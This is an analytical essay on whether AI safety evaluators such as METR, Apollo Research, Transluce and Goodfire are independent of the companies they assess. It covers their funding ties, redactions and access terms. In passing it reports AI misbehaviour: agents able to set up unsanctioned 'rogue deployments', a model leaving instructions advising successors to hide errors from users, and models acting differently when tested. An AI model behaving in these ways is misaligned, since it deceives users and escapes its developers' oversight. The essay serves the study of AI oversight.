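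Economists also dispute whether competition caused the inflation that Becker and Milbourn found. Becker and Milbourn checked that Fitch hadn't simply grown fastest in industries where borrowing or profits were rising. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines Fitch's growth in light of the rival view that agencies don't sacrifice their reputation by inflating ratings. Evidence from other markets is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that, between 2000 and 2016, incumbents rated governments higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. In insurance, the arrival of a second rating agency seems to have improved the quality of ratings. Competition also appears to help among stock analysts, but investors pay them indirectly, and their short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong.

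AI auditing resembles the bond market more than the stock analysts' market, but it provides less feedback than either. Bond ratings can eventually be checked against defaults. If an auditor accepts a developer's safety argument and nothing bad happens, the argument may have been sound or everyone may have been lucky. Without an equivalent of the default rate, a lenient auditor would go undetected, except perhaps after a public disaster. It would also be hard to notice if AI auditors as a group were becoming more generous, because they have no settled standard. Becker and Milbourn could detect such a shift in bond ratings because they had a common rating scale.

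An auditor's reputation among developers may matter more for its income than its reputation among the public. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor that loses one as a client could lose a large part of its possible work. Gujarat's auditors had a similar incentive to become known for leniency, although Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. An evaluator that depends on donations has to keep the trust of its donors instead, who may care about accuracy but may also prefer certain findings.

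Legal penalties could restrain auditors where reputation doesn't. Some accounting scholars argue that the threat of lawsuits is enough to offset pressure from clients. Moore and colleagues doubt it, because lawsuits are distant and uncertain while pressure from clients is immediate, and because people can't correct a bias they don't know they have. Their experiments can't settle the question because no participant faced a penalty for fraud. The study of government ratings found that increased regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share. In Gujarat, the possibility of decertification had little effect until someone began checking the readings, which suggests that penalties deter auditors only when there is a realistic chance of detection.

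### Company-sponsored drug studies

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine and concerns researchers rather than auditors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It drew on 75 papers, many of which compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

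In the Cochrane review, sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies were favourable, 63 or 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would be. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often (ratio 0.83), though this figure is based on only six papers. The review couldn't establish how much sponsored studies exaggerate a product's benefits. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers compared effect sizes but reported their data too differently to be combined.

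Standard checks for bias in the conduct of a study didn't explain the difference. Sponsors can use subtler methods, and the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) mentions the framing of the question and the design of the study. A company might, for example, test its new drug against a weak dose of an old one in an otherwise faultless trial. Part of the difference may also arise without any distortion, because companies have reason to abandon unpromising drugs before paying for large trials and so might sponsor more successes.

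Setting the scope of an AI assessment is the equivalent of framing the question. A developer could ask an evaluator to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons, but not how it behaves when working unsupervised for days. The evaluator could do excellent work and still produce a report that makes the model seem safer than it is. Refusing a fee does not prevent this if the developer decides what the evaluator may examine. AI evaluators often design their own tests, which gives some protection, whereas a drug company can write the plan for a trial itself. The mismatch between results and conclusions is also a good reason to read the findings of an AI assessment and not just its summary.

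There are still too few AI audits for a similar review. Suppose half of all reports by unpaid auditors were favourable, and payment raised that share as much as sponsorship does in medicine. Researchers would need about 200 comparable reports by paid auditors and 200 by unpaid ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. A field of a few dozen organisations is unlikely to produce that many for years. Until then, paid AI auditors could be as biased as sponsored drug studies, and nobody could show it from their reports.

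## Whether producers and promoters of safety research can audit it

Nobody can yet measure bias in AI audits directly, so critics argue from the auditors' circumstances. Put together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

1. An organisation that produces or promotes safety research has a stake in its own methods, in the importance of the risks it studies, in continued access to AI companies, and in the goodwill of funders and possible future employers.
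2. Stakes like these bias judgement.
3. Disclosing them does not remove the bias.
4. So the organisation's audits should not count as independent.

The argument is a much stronger reason not to call these audits independent than to ignore them, because a biased auditor can still find things out.

### METR's stakes

Critics have focused particularly on METR, and it publishes enough about itself to show which of these stakes it has. METR relies on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. According to CNBC (2026), METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it announced $71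 million in commitments, about five times the 2024 total, although these may cover several years.

METR therefore depends on AI companies for access to their models rather than for fees. Its home page lists 22 risk assessments and marks each as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Only three had no company involvement, and all three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that working with unreleased models, and using companies' products without paying the full cost, gives it a reason to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

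Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that accepting tokens from AI companies is much like accepting cash, since tokens are their main product. The comparison is only partly right, since METR can't pay salaries with tokens.

Some of METR's money may also come indirectly from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, and Gyges notes that its main funders are investors in Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

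The Substack author Kevin Bass made a similar accusation that week in a post that drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not check his claims, but it cites a Forbes estimate that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave a nonprofit vehicle up to 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation, that stake could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and he gets no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said that the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient.

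These replies answer a charge of personal greed, but a foundation can also want its assets to grow. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, already runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan argues that scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations.

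This incentive is probably weak for a single evaluator. Suppose a harsh report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, and a foundation with a $7 billion stake spent 5% of its assets each year. The foundation would have about $3.5 million less to spend each year across all its causes, and the evaluator might not notice its share of the loss. The donors' opinions probably matter more, because an evaluator knows what its donors believe about AI and can guess which findings would disappoint them without knowing what shares they own.

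METR's stake in its own research is easier to see in its work. In May 2026 it reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The criticism may well be right, but METR was relying on its own findings to judge Anthropic's report.

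METR has also disclosed personal ties to AI companies. It shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of their staff, and some people working directly on one assessment had close personal relationships with such staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR is less likely than most nonprofits to lose people over pay, since it advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies. But the companies can also offer shares, which may be worth far more than the salary.

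METR has all the stakes the critics list and has disclosed several of them. How much these stakes affect its findings is still in dispute.

### Bak-Coleman's map

In November 2026 Bak-Coleman published an interactive map of how money and staff move among AI companies, charities and the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum. In his summary, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Rajiv Dattani, for example, was METR's chief operating officer, now sits on its board, and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which runs a pooled fund that supports METR.

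If the links are accurate, the map is good evidence that many of these organisations did not develop separately from the industry they assess. It also suggests that twelve evaluators provide fewer than twelve independent opinions, because people who share funders and former colleagues may also share assumptions.

The map can't show whether any of these links changed a finding. A grant that pays this year's salaries can look the same on it as a job someone left five years ago, though the grant matters more. One would also expect tangled links in such a small field, whether or not its members are honest. No one has made the comparison needed to show that the links matter, such as testing whether evaluators with closer ties to Anthropic judged its models more favorably than other evaluators judged the same models.

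Bak-Coleman says his point concerns the structure rather than individual intentions, and asks whether the public can be expected to trust that structure. He doesn't claim to have found misconduct by anyone. He also warns that his map is not exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to make it.

People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing to their standard, AEF-1, which calls for evaluators to disclose various conflicts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) answered that the standard is full of loopholes. Disclosure is also only a partial reply, because evaluators who disclose a shared funder still have that funder. Bak-Coleman had also predicted that some people would point out that investors had moved their stakes to charities and that former employees had sold their shares. Selling shares removes a financial interest, but perhaps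 not friendships or habits of thought.

### Which way the bias would run

The four-step argument doesn't establish which way an evaluator would be biased, and evaluators can have opposing incentives. An evaluator that raises money by warning about AI has some reason to find danger, while one that wants to be invited back, or whose staff hope to work for the company, has reason to find no danger.

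METR has described in some detail the pressure on auditors to be mild. In early 2026 it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the need for good working relationships affected how METR designed the process, though METR stands by its conclusions. For example, companies could withdraw without anyone outside knowing, and METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

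Leaving out claims one can't defend is good practice, but METR cites this as an example of how its relationships with companies affected its judgement. This suggests that it might have included some of these claims in a report on a company it didn't need.

Opposite pulls on an evaluator don't necessarily cancel out. An evaluator could satisfy both donors and companies by reporting that AI is very dangerous in general but that each company is handling it reasonably well. Donors would get their warning, and no company would have a reason to withdraw access. METR's report on the four companies partly fits this pattern, since it describes a growing risk across the industry and avoids ranking the companies. The report would also look like this if METR had simply reported what it found.

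METR's review in May fits the pattern less well. METR still depended on Anthropic for access when it published the review, but it judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

A simple calculation shows why such a finding deserves more weight than a favourable one. Suppose half of all safety arguments are sound. A neutral auditor approves 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones, while a lenient auditor approves 95% and 50%. (These numbers are made up.)

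| | Neutral auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an approved argument is sound | 82% | 66% |
| Probability that a rejected argument is unsound | 89% | 91% |

Leniency makes an auditor's approvals much less informative, but not its rejections. If METR leans towards the companies, readers should discount its agreement with Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025, but not its criticism in May 2026. If METR leans towards alarm, they should do the opposite. Readers who don't know which way it leans can't confidently make either correction.

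### METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Some alarming findings don't hurt the company being audited, which makes it harder to tell which way an auditor leans. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its AI development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

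This is bad news for anyone who worries that AI will soon outrun human control, but investors could read it as a sign that the company's products are improving twice as fast as before. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to list on the stock market. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions and that many of them matched his own. METR's mission, its donors' concerns and Anthropic's share price could all have favoured the same finding.

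Some signs suggest that this didn't decide the result. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of its technical staff, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The team could still have exaggerated a result that surprised them, but it's hard to accuse them of assuming it from the start.

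METR also treated a much more dramatic number as very weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model let them work about 12 times as fast, but METR noted that people had answered with little effort and that faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. In May it had raised similar doubts about a staff survey that Anthropic used in a reassuring argument. METR was sceptical both times, although an evaluator would have had reason to accept the Slack estimate if it wanted to raise the alarm, or the survey if it wanted to please the company.

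The estimate still depends on Anthropic in other ways. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the main measurement, a 1.9x speedup, comes from Anthropic's own version of an index of benchmark scores. METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may therefore overstate real progress.

Two disclosures give the sceptic stronger evidence. The first, which Bak-Coleman found, is METR's disclosure that one of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. An accounting firm would normally take such a person off the audit. How much this mattered depends on what the evaluator contributed. It isn't obvious which finding a job candidate would have favoured, but wanting to please a prospective employer could affect many small decisions, such as which redactions to contest.

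The other concerns evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact information that wasn't public, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. This makes the job talks more serious, because outsiders can't check the evidence to see whether the evaluators read it fairly.

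### What disclosure can do

The sceptic is right that disclosure doesn't remove a bias. Disclosure helps most when it reaches someone who can act on it, such as a manager who can reassign an evaluator seeking a job at the company.

FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when disclosure comes late. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. It tested capability rather than safety, but the conflict of interest was of the same kind. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support only on 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

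Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had barred disclosure until around the launch of o3, and conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch kept a separate set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see.

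The early score may have been obtained honestly, but the mathematicians still lost the chance to decide whether they wanted to write problems for OpenAI, and later disclosure could not restore it.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%. This shows that Epoch was willing to publish an awkward result about a company that had paid it, though months of criticism over the funding may have made it more willing. The score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the two tests used different versions of the model, different amounts of computing power and somewhat different problems.

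### Goodfire and Transluce

OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Most discussion of conflicts concerns an auditor's ties to the company it assesses, rather than to that company's rivals.

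Goodfire could be biased for or against OpenAI. Its investor, Anthropic, might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, while Goodfire presumably wants OpenAI to keep working with it. The investment also creates a confidentiality risk, because an assessor inside OpenAI may learn things that Anthropic would like to know. OpenAI has good reason to guard against this, most obviously by restricting what Goodfire can see. The public could then get a less thorough assessment even if nobody at Goodfire favoured Anthropic.

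Transluce combines a different set of roles. Its *Governance* lists incident investigations and evaluations alongside Docent, a product for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Transluce also founded the AI Evaluator Forum. If a developer used Docent to find misbehaving agents and Transluce then assessed how well the developer did this, Transluce would be judging its own tool. It would also have an interest in concluding that a developer needed better software for studying its agents. There is no evidence that either problem has occurred. The first has a simple solution, since another evaluator could assess the developers that rely on Docent.

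An evaluator can withdraw from the few audits that involve its product, but it can't withdraw from every audit because it believes AI is dangerous. The sceptic therefore has more to gain from objecting to the narrower conflicts, which evaluators can avoid.

### The case for letting them audit

Defenders of these organisations argue that few others have the skill to audit safety research, that refusing fees removes the most obvious threat to independence, and that anyone can check published methods.

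The argument from skill is a strong reason for people who do safety research to take part in audits, but it doesn't show that they should also deliver the verdict. The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes developing the science as METR's top priority, and invites people to help METR support governments or other auditors who would run tests that METR designs. Under that division of labour, the designers would contribute their skill, and someone with less at stake would decide what the results meant. The auditor would still depend on METR's methods, and might apply them badly.

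The shortage of other evaluators may also be less severe than it looks. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can do evaluations too. But they would need access, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A company could make a particular evaluator seem indispensable by giving nobody else access.

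The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that an auditor that refuses fees may still wonder whether an unfavourable report will leave it without future work. Not every evaluator can afford to work without pay, either. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and has said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

The argument that anyone can check the methods is stronger for some audits than for others. When METR tests a model that anyone can download, a critic can run similar tests and publish a different answer. But nobody else outside Anthropic can repeat METR's examination of the company's internal data, and the redactions may hide the evidence that mattered most. The deepest audits tend to be the hardest to check, and only a few organisations get to carry them out, so this defence is weakest where the public most needs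 an auditor it can trust.

### When each side is right

The sceptic's conclusion follows if "independent" means roughly what it means in accountancy, where a serious enough threat to independence disqualifies an auditor even if it didn't change the result. By that standard, a review team probably shouldn't be called independent if the company invited it in and one of its members is discussing a job there, however careful its work.

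An auditor's likely bias is a reason to ignore the audit only if the bias is large compared with what the auditor learned and runs in the same direction as the finding. Even a lenient audit can be worth having if readers have no other source of information, but a good result should reassure them less than the same result from a more neutral auditor.

The defenders' conclusion follows when other people can repeat the work, staff with a personal stake take no part in the judgement, and nobody equally skilled has fewer ties. It also follows for any finding that clearly goes against the auditor's interests. METR's tests of the DeepSeek and Qwen models come close to meeting these conditions, because METR didn't need the companies' cooperation and others can test the same models. Its November assessment of Anthropic meets fewer of them. Readers have reason to take its estimate seriously, since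 METR appears not to have been swayed by more dramatic evidence and nobody outside the company has a better estimate. But they are mostly trusting METR's judgement, and a sceptic can fairly ask why Anthropic should choose its own assessor.

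## Terms of access and publication for evaluators inside AI companies

An evaluator with no troubling ties can still produce a weak report if the company controls the work closely enough. For each engagement, it therefore matters who chose the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator may see, which staff it may interview, who edits the report, and who decides whether the evaluator is invited back. These terms can differ a lot between engagements by the same evaluator. METR could test DeepSeek's models without anyone's permission, but it could study Anthropic's internal data only on terms that Anthropic accepted.

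These terms matter most for embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access to its internal models, data or staff. Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. A model could do serious harm inside the company long before then, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model is running. Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. To address these problems, an evaluator needs more access to the company, which the company can refuse to give.

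### The open letter of September 2026

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). On 18 September AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which sets five minimum conditions for such work:

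1. Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and encourage them to share where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
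3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Companies may redact only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits, and funding that would survive a harsh report.
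5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Data belonging to customers and other third parties is an exception.

Some signatories work at METR and Transluce, so they could expect to do this work themselves and would benefit from generous terms. But many other signatories, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, are unlikely to work as embedded evaluators, and most of the conditions would help readers of the reports as much as the evaluators who write them. The letter is a reasonable standard for judging such terms, though it has some gaps.

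The letter lets companies choose their evaluators, and pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Gujarat's polluting plants could influence their auditors even without a contingent fee, because they could choose a different auditor later. The letter also doesn't specify who decides whether an interest in intellectual property is "critical". It calls for candid conversations with staff but protects only the evaluators from retaliation, even though an employee who tells an evaluator something embarrassing may have more to lose.

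### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach before the letter existed, so nobody designed the investigation to meet the letter's conditions. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI. Reuters reports that the investigators instead spent six days there over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. With three investigators, the total was at most 18 person-days on site.

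To their credit, the investigators noticed the gaps. But outsiders can usually notice a gap only if something else in the records refers to it, such as a reply to a missing message. If a whole set of records had been missing and nothing else referred to it, the investigators might never have known. Someone with an employee's access could have searched the systems directly, which is a good argument for the fifth condition.

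The investigators also had more material than they could read. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, quotes them admitting that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More days on site would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because he also said there aren't yet good methods for understanding what many agents are doing together.

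This weakness affects reports that nothing was found more than reports of misbehaviour. If an analysing agent finds a message in which another agent plans an attack, a person can check the finding by reading that message, but checking a report that 10,000 pages contain nothing of interest requires reading all of them. The investigation is therefore better evidence for the misbehaviour it found than for the absence of anything worse. The problem would be larger if any of the analysing agents ran on the same family of models as the agents under investigation, because they would share blind spots.

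OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that, apart from the redactions, the report had lost nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. Editing for clarity is harmless, but changing the emphasis is more worrying because people who skim a long report will mostly remember what it stresses.

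METR and Redwood also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. The letter's fourth condition would not have removed this pressure, because METR takes no money from AI companies and so already had funding that OpenAI couldn't cut off. Even a guarantee that OpenAI would invite them back might not have been enough, since the investigators were thinking about developers in general. If companies can refuse to be investigated, anyone who wants more investigations has a reason to be lenient with those that agree. A legal duty to admit investigators would weaken that reason considerably.

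### Faculty and the right to approve reports

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, may not meet the letter's first condition, which rules out other significant business with the company under evaluation, because Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. Anthropic arguably accounts for too little of Accenture's revenue to be significant, but the people at Accenture who run the partnership probably care about it a great deal. Faculty's independence would therefore depend largely on whether they have any influence over its evaluators.

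When Anthropic announced the engagement, it said the two sides were still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report their findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Outsiders couldn't judge from the announcement whether to trust Faculty's reports, because the terms of access and reporting weren't settled.

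Evaluators were negotiating over the same terms with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. The sources were anonymous, and either side in a negotiation may ask for more than it expects to get.

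Anthropic disputed parts of this account, saying it didn't accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said evaluators that had worked with it before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work and established a relationship with the company. OpenAI also disputed parts of the account, saying it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

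Anthropic's reply concedes a good deal, since an evaluator doesn't have full editorial control if the company must approve its report. A new firm could well misunderstand something about Anthropic's models, but Anthropic could correct the mistake with only a right to comment. A right of approval also lets it block correct findings. If evaluators gain the freedom to publish by building a good relationship with Anthropic, a new firm has a strong incentive to make its first few reports agreeable. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, this would affect the one evaluator that also has a commercial partnership to protect.

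OpenAI's reply is more reassuring, but it depends heavily on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside an AI company is nonpublic. If the company can call all of it confidential, a right to remove confidential information is close to a right to approve the report.

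OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. These would give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible when a report describes a way around a safeguard, since criminals could use the description until the company fixes the fault. It is less sensible if the waiting period has no fixed end, because a company could then postpone a report indefinitely by not fixing the problem.

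### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors. ITPro quotes OpenAI's offer of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). How much access each assessor gets depends on its task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest engagement whose length has been published. Its team will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an example OpenAI had published, in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors from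 users. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project to review OpenAI's own tests for such behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the work by METR and Goodfire.

| Assessor | Task | Time and access | Reporting and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring systems | Two public reports; OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to |
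| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; the parties have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of its monitoring | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run; the scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating at tasks | Six weeks on site; models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings for both OpenAI and the public |
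| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

If all six of Apollo's people work full time, they will spend about 500 working days at OpenAI, nearly 30 times as many as the Hugging Face investigators did. This is a large improvement, but it also suggests that the earlier investigators had time to cover very little.

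METR's first assessment covers one very large reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, which can also teach it to cheat. METR has unusual freedom to decide what to look for within the run and to design its own experiments, so it has a fair chance of finding failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, though it won't learn much about other runs. Mother Jones notes that METR had published a broader proposal in October, which said that outsiders would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment would be narrower.

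Transluce's project is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls a confirmatory assessment, because it starts from OpenAI's own tests. It could show that a test is too weak to catch a deceptive model. But if OpenAI has approved only some of the relevant documents and researchers, Transluce may struggle to identify missing tests.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and hardly resembles an audit. Mowshowitz, a blogger who broadly welcomes all four projects, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The letter disqualifies an evaluator owned by a frontier developer, but it doesn't cover one that a developer might want to buy. Goodfire's refusal suggests that it wasn't willing to do whatever OpenAI wanted, but the possibility of a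 later sale would still give its shareholders a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Having four assessors may not fully satisfy the second condition, because the letter also encourages assessors to share how their conclusions differ, and these four will mostly answer different questions. The main exception is that Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour in training. If they examine some of the same records and reach different conclusions, the disagreement could be more informative than either report alone.

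Apollo may have a self-review problem. It previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test methods of training models not to scheme against their developers, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. The earlier work was partly an attempt to break those methods, so Apollo hasn't staked its reputation on their success, but it might still overlook a weakness that its earlier tests missed.

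One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear attempt would refute this, but no realistic amount of checking could prove it. Suppose Apollo reads 10,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no attempts. If a proportion *p* of all records contain one, the probability of finding none is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. So Apollo could be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than that, but a million records could still contain about 300 attempts.

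This calculation assumes that Apollo recognises every attempt it reads and that its sample is random. Whether the sample is random depends on the terms of access. According to UA.News, the agreement covers specific models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create security risks or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. If the withheld records differ from the rest, Apollo cannot learn about them from even a very large sample of what remains.

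Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, without mentioning Altman's promise of "employee-like access". The accord is easier to meet than that promise because it is a single page that lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't explain how to carry it out. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, defended the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use. She may be right about the depth, but critics complain mainly about the breadth, and the letter's fifth condition requires both.

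### Talking to employees

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group called Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees help assessors find blind spots, which is a strong point because an assessor can ask for a document only if she suspects it exists. An employee's passing remark about an abandoned test might be more useful to her than a week of reading files.

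Apollo may suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides which ones it can speak to. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. So an engineer who thinks her team is hiding something can't tell Apollo privately. Approaching Apollo would be risky for her, and if she knows the rule, she will probably stay quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. That helps when Apollo already knows whom it wants to interview, but it doesn't give the engineer a private way to come forward.

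Apollo can't publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting such a rule. Employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a published report could turn an offhand comment into an official admission. A careful assessor would want to confirm the comment anyway. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report when the only evidence for it is that several employees said it. The right to disclose a refusal discourages this, because readers will wonder what OpenAI wouldn't confirm. The deterrent may be weak, however, if Apollo can't tell readers what the statement was about.

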